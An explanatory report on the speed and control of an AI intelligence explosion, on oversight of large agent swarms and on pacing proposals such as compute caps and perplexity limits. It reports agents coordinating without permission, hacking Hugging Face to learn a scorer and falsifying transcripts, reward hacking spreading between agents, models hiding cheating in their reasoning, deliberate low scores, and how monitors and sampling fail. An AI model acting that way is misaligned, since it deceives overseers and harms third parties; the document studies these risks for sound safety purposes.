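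A company may be able to undo a mistake simply by going back to last month's model. But a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could have corrupted the successors it helped build. The company would then have to find a version from before the fault appeared. It would also need people who could still do the research themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that staff may lose that expertise as AI takes over more of the work. Some mistakes are permanent, such as letting thieves copy a model's weights.

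Speed makes all of this harder because more happens before people can respond. Suppose people need a time T to notice a problem, agree on what to do and act. If AI is progressing at m times today's pace, it will advance as much in that time as it would in m × T at today's pace. If m is 10, AI would make about two years' worth of progress at today's pace during an 11-week investigation. If people had prepared a response in advance and could carry it out in two days, AI would make less than three weeks' worth.

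### Who would be in control?

One group could control a capability explosion while everyone else had no control over it. AI companies currently have the most direct control, since they decide what to train and when to stop. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises Kokotajlo's worry that one to three companies could take all the jobs while choosing their AI systems' values in private. Alexander counts "permanent techno-oligarchy" as a possible result of a poorly controlled explosion, even though the oligarchs would have plenty of control.

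A government could overrule the companies, but it might abuse that power. Chan and colleagues point out that a badly designed law could let officials slow research everywhere except at a favoured company. Governments have also always needed many people to cooperate, and automation could remove that check. A leader whose AI systems run the key functions of the state would need fewer willing officials to seize power. Forethought uses the term "human takeover" for the general danger that whoever controls superintelligence will seize power.

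The public normally exercises control through elections, courts and laws. At ten times today's pace, 20 years of progress would happen in the two years between US congressional elections. Voters could still have a say if their representatives set the rules beforehand, including who may order a pause and on what evidence.

AI systems acting on people's behalf could respond fast enough. People would then have to trust those systems and decide whether they could ever take the power back.

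### Why speed and control are separate questions

OpenAI's Sam Altman once described the future of AI with a two-by-two grid, in which AGI arrives soon or late and the takeoff is slow or fast. He thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes him and tries to make the best case for this view, without fully endorsing it. It argues that a slow takeoff gives governments time to respond, lets researchers study powerful systems before stronger ones exist, and allows them to use each generation to help make the next one safe.

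These are good reasons to expect a slow takeoff to be easier to control. But Altman's grid leaves out whether anyone would use the extra time well. A different grid separates that question from the speed of the takeoff.

| | Controlled | Uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Years of progress in months, with auditors inside the companies and a working way to pause the research | *AI 2027*: research accelerates until a misaligned superintelligence exists by the end of 2027 |
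| Slow | Plan A: the United States and China verify that neither is racing ahead, and AI improves at a regular pace | The "silent consensus": AI gradually takes charge of companies and governments because people think it inevitable |

The fast, controlled example combines several of Chan and colleagues' proposals. The fast, uncontrolled one is the scenario in *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others. All four examples are proposals or predictions, so the table shows that the combinations are conceivable, not that they are equally likely.

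The slow, uncontrolled case is the least familiar. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described it in a Harvard lecture in October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the industry has largely accepted that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, not necessarily because they think it is good. Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), the published version of the lecture, is about how people could keep control of their institutions. A shift of control to AI could take decades, with someone approving every step, and still leave people unable to reverse it.

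### Is an explosion uncontrollable by its nature?

Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control if the current race continues, because progress would be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar and their work too complex to understand. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, warn more generally that an AI vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning that it pursued exactly the aims people intended.

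Slowing down would give people longer to get used to each new system, but the work would still be complex. People can sometimes manage without understanding the work. Nobody had to read every line of the agents' proof about finite simple groups, because a computer could check it. But no similar check exists for whether an agent will still follow instructions next year, when it is more capable and has more opportunities to ignore them. The complexity argument is therefore a strong reason to expect trouble at some level of capability, but we can't use it to work out how high that level is.

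In the equation Chan and colleagues use, an explosion can still be stopped. The growth rate of software quality is k^λ × A^(λ − β), where k depends on how many chips the agents have. If people switch off all the chips, k is zero and progress stops.

Switching off half the chips does much less. It slows progress immediately, but if r is above 1, progress speeds up again as the software improves and returns to its old pace once the software is 2^(r/(r − 1)) times as good. That is 8 times if r is 1.5 and 64 times if r is 1.2. To hold the pace down, people would have to keep removing chips for as long as r stayed above 1.

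A commenter on the essay about slow takeoff objects that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. The equation partly supports this objection, since the technology determines r, but people decide how many chips to use. Many companies and countries make that decision separately, and any that cut back alone may fall behind.

Even some of the most alarmed forecasters don't treat loss of control as inevitable. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better, which makes sense only if people can still stop in time.

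### Would slow adoption leave people in charge?

A more optimistic argument is that AI will change the world too slowly to escape the control of human organisations. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", the ability to solve problems using technology. Human intelligence has barely changed over recorded history, but techne has improved enormously, and techne also varies more from person to person. If the human range is wide, a machine should take longer to move from the bottom to the top, so Jebari and Lundborg expect a prolonged transition. They conclude that human organisations could control AI, and that researchers should work on how to do so.

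Recent progress casts some doubt on the first step. In about two years, Claude went from completing four-minute tasks to completing tasks of at least 16 hours. METR's tests let models use software tools, so they measure something closer to techne than to intelligence alone. But the test tasks are much tidier than running a factory or a ministry, where AI may take far longer to cross the human range.

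Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that a similar view explains much of the disagreement about AI risk. Many people who aren't very worried expect AGI soon but think it will transform the physical world slowly. To make the disagreement precise, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. By Amdahl's law, a field that spends half its time waiting for physical work could make at most two years of progress per calendar year, unless AI also shortened the waiting.

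Businesses may also be slow to adopt AI. In one scenario in *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), companies take years to fit AI into complicated processes because they have to customise it, review its security and train staff, so investors lose patience and stop funding the largest training projects. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see even AI's role in AI research as fairly ordinary, comparable to replacing paper with spreadsheets.

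Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could hold back even superhuman systems. But the constraints on useful work don't always apply to harm. In their example, AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. Slow adoption could therefore delay the defence more than the attack.

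Slow adoption would also do little to slow the AI companies, which adopt their own systems first. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 26% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. An AI company could lose control of a new model while hospitals and law firms were still testing its much weaker model from the year before. The argument from slow adoption is therefore more convincing for the wider economy than for the laboratories where an explosion would begin.

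### Could people safely hand control to aligned AI?

Some people think humanity should eventually put a trustworthy AI in charge, a view critics call "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a large AI company says that rule by AI is not his preferred outcome, but he sees no other option after superintelligence and fears extinction more. Teslo finds that many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. This estimate is one observer's impression of a community that is hard to define. Amodei has rejected the suggestion that he or Anthropic supports the idea.

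The strongest argument for handing control to AI is that people may be too slow to manage an explosion, so a well-meaning AI in charge would be safer than several reckless ones competing. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) dislikes the idea but thinks the proposed alternatives are either worse or unstable, apart from not building superintelligence at all. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes one alternative, in which people stay in control by using aligned AI systems to monitor the others and keep ahead of them. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a limit on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce.

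Ordinary delegation is different from a handover. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who uses a coding agent already lets AI make some decisions. But the user can still read the result, reject it and close the session. After a handover, people could no longer stop the system or undo its mistakes, so the outcome would depend on whether it had the right aims.

Handing control to an AI because its aims seem good is risky, because the evidence for those aims would come from a time when people could still switch it off. An AI might behave well then because it had good aims, or because it knew that bad behaviour would get it shut down. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight of AI by AI an unsolved problem. Forethought argues that even an aligned superintelligence would arrive too late for some challenges of an intelligence explosion, so people can't leave them all to it.

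People could also give up control without deciding to. For example, a company might still have the legal right to overrule its AI systems long after every employee who could judge their work had left.

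## Can people oversee agents that outnumber and outpace them?

People can read only a tiny fraction of what thousands of agents write, so they have to check selectively or have other AI systems check for them. Neither method is reliable yet. In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents spent days cooperating without permission, and investigators later had to rely on AI to read the records.

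### How much could people read?

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or 41 tokens a second each. At 40 tokens a second, an agent writes 30 words a second, or 108,000 an hour. If it runs all week without stopping, and a person reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, one agent writes as much as 30 people can read.

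| Agents | Full-time readers needed | Share that 1,000 readers could cover | Words the agents write in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 3.3% | 108 million |
| 30,000 | 900,000 | 0.11% | 3.2 billion |
| 1 million | 30 million | 0.003% | 108 billion |

The middle row is close to a real case. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A thousand people who did nothing but read would cover about one word in 900 of the agents' output. If they skimmed four times as fast and looked only at the most important tenth, they would still cover less than 5% of that tenth.

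Delays in human oversight matter as much as the volume of agents' work. In an hour when nobody responds, an agent writes about as many words as a long novel. If each request to the model produces 444 tokens, the median in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions, the agent also takes about 320 actions in that hour, such as running a command or editing a file. Thirty thousand agents would take about 10 million actions in the same hour. If something goes wrong at 6 p.m. and nobody looks until 9 a.m., each agent has had time for almost 5,000 actions.

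Most of this text is harmless, and nobody needs to read all of it. One person would need about 3,000 working years to read everything the Navier–Stokes agents wrote, but their result fitted into a 166-page report. Producing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours. Few other kinds of work can be checked that way. Gusev and Bernal Neira had agents work on several areas of optimisation theory and physical science, without giving them any ideas, and within weeks had more drafts and proofs than they could review in months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but could not say how much of the rest was right.

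### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were among tens of thousands that OpenAI had started on a set of cybersecurity tests. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages even though they were supposed to work alone, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

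The test designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken in the way the task demands. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some came across traces of other agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started a message board. More than 50 agents joined within hours, and by 13 July the agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents also organised themselves. One coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn more about the scoring. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find out how the scorer worked. The attack began in earnest on 11 July, and hundreds of agents switched to it within hours. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for some time soon joined. Agents acknowledged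 in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

Working in large numbers probably made the agents more capable. METR thinks they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with much more time. But the agents did not find the general method of cheating they were looking for during the period METR studied, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped.

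Speed explains less of the failure than it seems to. About 63,000 of the posts were ordinary messages, and at a minute each, 26 people could have read them in a working week. Many were hard to understand out of context, but a few readers would surely have noticed that the agents were talking to one another. OpenAI has also said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so people had about two months to discover the practice, not just a few hours. METR did not examine why OpenAI's safeguards failed, because the two had agreed to leave that question out.

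The incident is also weak evidence about products the public uses. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual cybersecurity filters switched off for the tests. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.

### Checking a sample

People could read a small random sample of sessions and use it to estimate how the rest behaved. If a share p of all sessions contains some fault, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions include at least one faulty one is

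1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of sessions are faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one. That chance is about the same whether the company runs 30,000 sessions or a million, so sampling still works when there are many sessions, but it can easily miss rare faults. If only one session in 30,000 is faulty, a sample of 300 has a 1% chance of including it, and one session may be enough for an agent to steal a model's weights.

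Even a small sample of transcripts can take a long time to read. The transcripts in METR's investigation often ran to many millions of tokens. A person would need 50 hours to read a transcript of just one million tokens, and about seven working years to read 300 transcripts of that length.

The records also have to be accurate. In the Hugging Face incident, agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they believed the automated scorer would read them, though OpenAI had never built that check. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. METR describes these as small, obvious tests, but it might have missed subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Even so, a falsified transcript would mislead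 anyone who relied on it.

A sample can go out of date quickly if agents copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 networks of 256 agents worked on a programming problem over five rounds. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours, and in each network the researchers planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planting to 30% three rounds later. Someone who sampled only the first of those rounds would have underestimated the later cheating by almost two-thirds.

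Larger teams alone did not cause the cheating. When agents had no earlier work to look at, only 2 of 159 in teams of 256 cheated, and none of 155 in teams of seven did. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Where cheating spreads through contact, people could find more of it by checking the neighbours of a known cheat than by checking sessions at random.

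### Checking only the decisions that matter

People could instead let agents do routine work freely and require approval for actions that might do serious or permanent harm. This works only if people identify those actions in advance, the software holds each one until someone approves or rejects it, and there are enough people to review them.

Suppose a company's 30,000 agents take 10 million actions an hour and one in 10,000 needs human approval, which makes 1,000 decisions an hour. If each decision takes five minutes, the company needs about 83 reviewers on duty at any time, or about 350 employees to cover the whole week. If one action in 1,000 needs approval, it needs about 3,500 employees. Every request also leaves an agent waiting, which gives the company a reason to require approval for fewer actions and tired reviewers a reason to approve requests without reading them.

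The list can also miss a danger that no single action reveals. One message between agents looks unimportant, but thousands can add up to an attack. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. In one example, Anthropic's agents coordinated while pressing an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code.

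In research, releasing a correct result may be the dangerous step. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that scientific reviewers ask whether a result is right, new and useful, but not whether anyone should have produced it. They cite a case in which researchers redirected a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules, and it proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. They want people to decide where approval is necessary by asking how much harm a result could do and whether anyone could undo it.

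Even a well-chosen checkpoint is useless if nobody responds in time. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri, Cross, Genewein and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics conference simulated at Google DeepMind. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a hundred agents worked on 71 conjectures under instructions not to cheat. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Fourteen per cent of the agents cheated, and about a quarter complained.

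One agent sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. According to Frontier, the rest of the contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, and people read the complaints only after it was over.

With only a hundred agents, there were few enough complaints for one person to handle. If 25 agents had each written 250 words, someone could have read everything in 25 minutes and acted well before finishing. We can't tell from the experiment how well people would have responded, because the organisers ran it in an isolated system where they could safely let the cheating continue. They could also have made the contest pause automatically after, say, five complaints. That would have removed the delay of waiting for a person, but it would also have let any five agents stop an honest contest.

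### Having AI check AI

Only an AI checker can read as fast as agents write. Frontier reports that automated monitors at Anthropic check agents' actions before they take effect, while people supervise the work.

A monitor can be quite accurate and still raise more alarms than people can check. If it wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, 30,000 agents would set off about 10,000 false alarms an hour. At five minutes per alarm, the company would need more than 800 people on duty to review them. It could use a second AI system to sort the alarms, but people would then depend on that system's judgement too.

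METR's investigation shows both the value and the weakness of AI checkers. Three people spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. If the average transcript was only a million tokens long, one person would have needed 31 working years to read them all. The investigators' own agents could read that much in just over three minutes at the fastest rate OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI supplied free, and METR says they could not have done the work in that time without AI.

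The analysis agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow, which left the investigators with a smaller version of their original problem.

Some of the mistakes reflected the analysis agents' tendency to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the behaviour, it suggested the first one might have exaggerated the problem. METR found no sign that either agent was lying, but both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the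 two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose one checker misses 10% of faults. Adding a second whose mistakes are independent of the first's would cut that to 1%, but adding a copy that misses exactly the same faults would leave it at 10%. If half of the faults that a single checker misses are ones that no copy of the model can recognise, a thousand copies would still miss 5% of all faults.

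Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result. A new session starts without the first agent's text, which may help it notice a mistake, but it has the same weights if it runs on the same model. Another company's model would help more, though Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that models trained on similar data also share errors. Anderson raises a related concern that bad behaviour could be correlated across copies of the supervised agents, in which case the checker and the agents it checks could go wrong at the same time.

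People therefore need to measure how often the checkers fail. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose auditing a sample of AI reviews and publishing the error rate. A company could also plant known faults and count how many its monitors find. Both tests depend on people who can recognise a fault, and they reveal little about faults that nobody has thought of. Chan and colleagues note that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee, so an error rate measured on one model may understate the rate for the next.

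Gusev and Bernal Neira still think people can stay in control without keeping up with the agents. No chess player can follow everything a chess program does, but people decide what to use it for. People could likewise set the agents' goals, audit some of the results and, when the stakes are high, refuse to use work that nobody understands. They admit that the comparison has limits, since little depends on a chess move. They want research fields to train more people who could do this auditing, even though spending the same money on computing would produce more results.

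Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

Much of what METR learned about the agents' motives came from their written reasoning. The agents tried to falsify records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suspects this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning.

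In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, OpenAI researchers (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that cheated on coding tasks and often said so in its written reasoning. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat during training, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Anyone who counted only open mentions of cheating would have concluded that the model was behaving much better.

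This could happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Training makes whatever leads to a penalty less likely, and a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by cheating less or by mentioning it less. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

The experiments didn't measure how well people or monitors can supervise many agents at once. But training affects every copy of a model, so a penalty like this could make the reasoning of every copy less informative. A company with 30,000 agents could then lose one of its best warning signs for all of them on the day it switched to the new model.

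## Could the growth be held to a chosen pace?

Rules in one country could probably slow AI progress by months, perhaps by a year. They could limit how much computing developers use for AI research, or how soon developers use a new model to build the next one. Holding progress to a chosen pace for a decade would take an agreement between the United States and China that let each check the other's data centres. Much of the equipment for those checks doesn't exist yet, and better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on chips.

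Holding the growth to a chosen pace is usually called "pacing". According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause but complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice.

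### What could be limited?

A government could limit chips, the compute spent on AI research, the number of agents, the capability of models, or the use of new models in research.

| Limit on | How to check it | How it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers' sales records, power use, inspections | Hidden chips, and algorithms that get more from each chip |
| Compute for AI research | Audited logs of every job | Research disguised as customer work |
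| Number of agents | Server records | Faster or more capable agents |
| Capability of models | Tests, or how well a model predicts text | Gains that the test misses, or deliberately low scores |
| Use of new models in research | Logs of which model did which job | Running the new model on unmonitored chips |

A limit on the number of agents would be easy to get around, because a company could use the same chips to run far fewer agents, each much faster, often without losing any output.

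Chips are easier to count, because few companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But counting them doesn't show how they are used. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost every rule short of switching the chips off needs an audited account of how companies use them. Without one, a company could break the rule on chips that nobody monitors.

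### Capping the compute for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In its example, a company cuts that share from about two-thirds to a fifth, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Most of the chips stay busy and more of them earn money, which should make the cap easier for companies to accept. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

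Companies would log the chip-hours each job used and details such as the model, the data and the user, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen concede in supplements to the proposal that basic logs would not be reliable if companies were determined to cheat, but they estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could secretly use 21%, or 40% more than its allowance. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capability research. A study of why agents cheat, for example, may also teach a company how to make them more useful.

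A cap on research's share of compute doesn't limit how much the total can grow. Lowering the share from 66% to 15% cuts research compute 4.4-fold. But if the company's total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's has, research compute will be back to its old level after about a year and a half. More efficient software would offset the cut sooner. To hold the pace down for longer, regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the cap in chip-hours.

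### Making companies wait before they use a new model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

Waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because research continues with the older model. Suppose the new model would make research 25% faster. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 48 days with the new model, so it loses 12 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when AI contributes most to research, which is also when people would want to slow it.

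In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect with a model of AI progress. If the 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up its voluntary 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the first milestone would come about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. The company's six-week postponement of one training run would add only two or three days of delay, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

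In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. If a dangerous model were six generations away, six such waits would total 84 days, even if the company did no useful research during them. Amodei calls the wait a small first step, and Lifland sees some value in the practice.

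### Limiting how well a model predicts text

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI still considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

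Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores a week earlier. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text.

Perplexity depends on the probability that a model gives to each token that actually comes next. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

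(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. A minimum allowed perplexity of 3 would permit the first model and forbid the second. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead.

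Scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. If the first model divided the same text into two longer tokens and still gave the whole text a probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be 8 instead of 4, though it predicted the text equally well. Regulators could avoid this problem by measuring perplexity per character. The choice of test text also changes the score, and a company could train its model on that text.

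Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomes shared measures and agrees that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he objects that loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and that a limit based on loss would push labs to get more out of that training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Pushing labs toward reinforcement learning matters because it has alignment problems of its own. Labs could also use the time below a limit to look for better training methods, then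 jump ahead when the limit rose.

OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set at GPT-4's perplexity would still have allowed OpenAI to make most of the progress it made in those years. Perplexity has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3, so a limit would slow progress more now than it would have then.

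In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capability scores among open models of equal perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading closed models, which is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because developers unable to improve perplexity would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

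A company could also make a model look weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". It would predict ordinary text badly and so get a poor perplexity score. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit as one measure among several, but expect other limits to work better.

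### Who could order a slowdown?

All of these limits would be voluntary unless a government enforced them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. Chan and colleagues estimate that progress could be more than ten times as fast as today about 17 months after AI had fully automated its own research. If Congress waited for full automation before passing the law, the government might not be able to slow AI down until most of the acceleration had already happened.

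Officials would also need to be able to use the power quickly. Anthropic has suggested a fire drill for an intelligence explosion. An organiser could give company managers and government officials invented figures showing that research had tripled in speed, and time how long they took to agree on a response and carry it out. If research were moving at ten times today's pace, cutting that time from six weeks to one would avoid almost a year's worth of progress, measured at today's pace, before people could act.

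### Plan A

A slowdown in the United States alone can last only about as long as the country's lead over China, unless Americans are willing to lose that lead. Lifland thinks that learning how to make superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the lead. The most detailed proposal for a longer slowdown is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A rather than predicting it, but thinks it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

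The plan starts in the late 2020s. After several alarming advances in AI, the US government realises that it can't control the race, but fears that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down alone. The president proposes joint regulation, and China agrees. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China might do so because it shares many of America's worries about AI, and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it.

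Because neither side trusts the other, the agreement begins by controlling AI chips. The two governments tell the few companies that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They find existing chips through sales records and the power use of big data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5% of these chips. The chips then move to licensed data centres, where each country can watch what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, and might add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

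Each country also needs protection in case the other withdraws from the agreement. One option in the plan is to give each government a switch that can destroy the other's newer chips. Another is to put new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. After such destruction, both sides would be left with roughly the computing power they had when they signed.

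In the early 2030s, AI progress speeds up again under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Existing companies still train the models, and people worldwide can use them. The caps on compute are tradable, so a company that needs less than its share can sell the rest. The number of agents still doubles once or twice a year. That is slow compared with recent growth in the capacity to run them, but it would multiply the number of agents by 32 to 1,024 in five years.

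In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop raising the ceiling when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment, medicine and other problems. People don't have to trust them completely, because the data centres are built to hold them even if they try to escape. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. The data centres' connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades.

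Such slow connections would also limit how much of their work the agents could send out. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes in Dean's forecast, so a connection that needed 20 years to copy it would carry about 8 kilobytes a second. That is enough for the full output of around 50 agents writing 40 tokens a second each. A data centre with a million agents could send out their conclusions but almost none of their reasoning, so people would have to go inside to check it.

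The pause ends around 2040, if people are very confident by then that the AI systems are aligned. Governments give the systems the final say over a few things, such as nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy. The scenario then allows an intelligence explosion, although *Introducing Plan A* says everyone should wait until 2100 if the AI systems need that long to be sure it is safe. Plan A keeps people in control for longer, but it ends with a partial handover of power that would be difficult to reverse.

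### Would the agreement hold?

*Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that the agreement could not last forever. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed to train a dangerous model. Once a university's computers were enough, neither country could be sure that the other wasn't hiding a project. The plan therefore aims to finish the most important safety work within a decade or two, before that happens.

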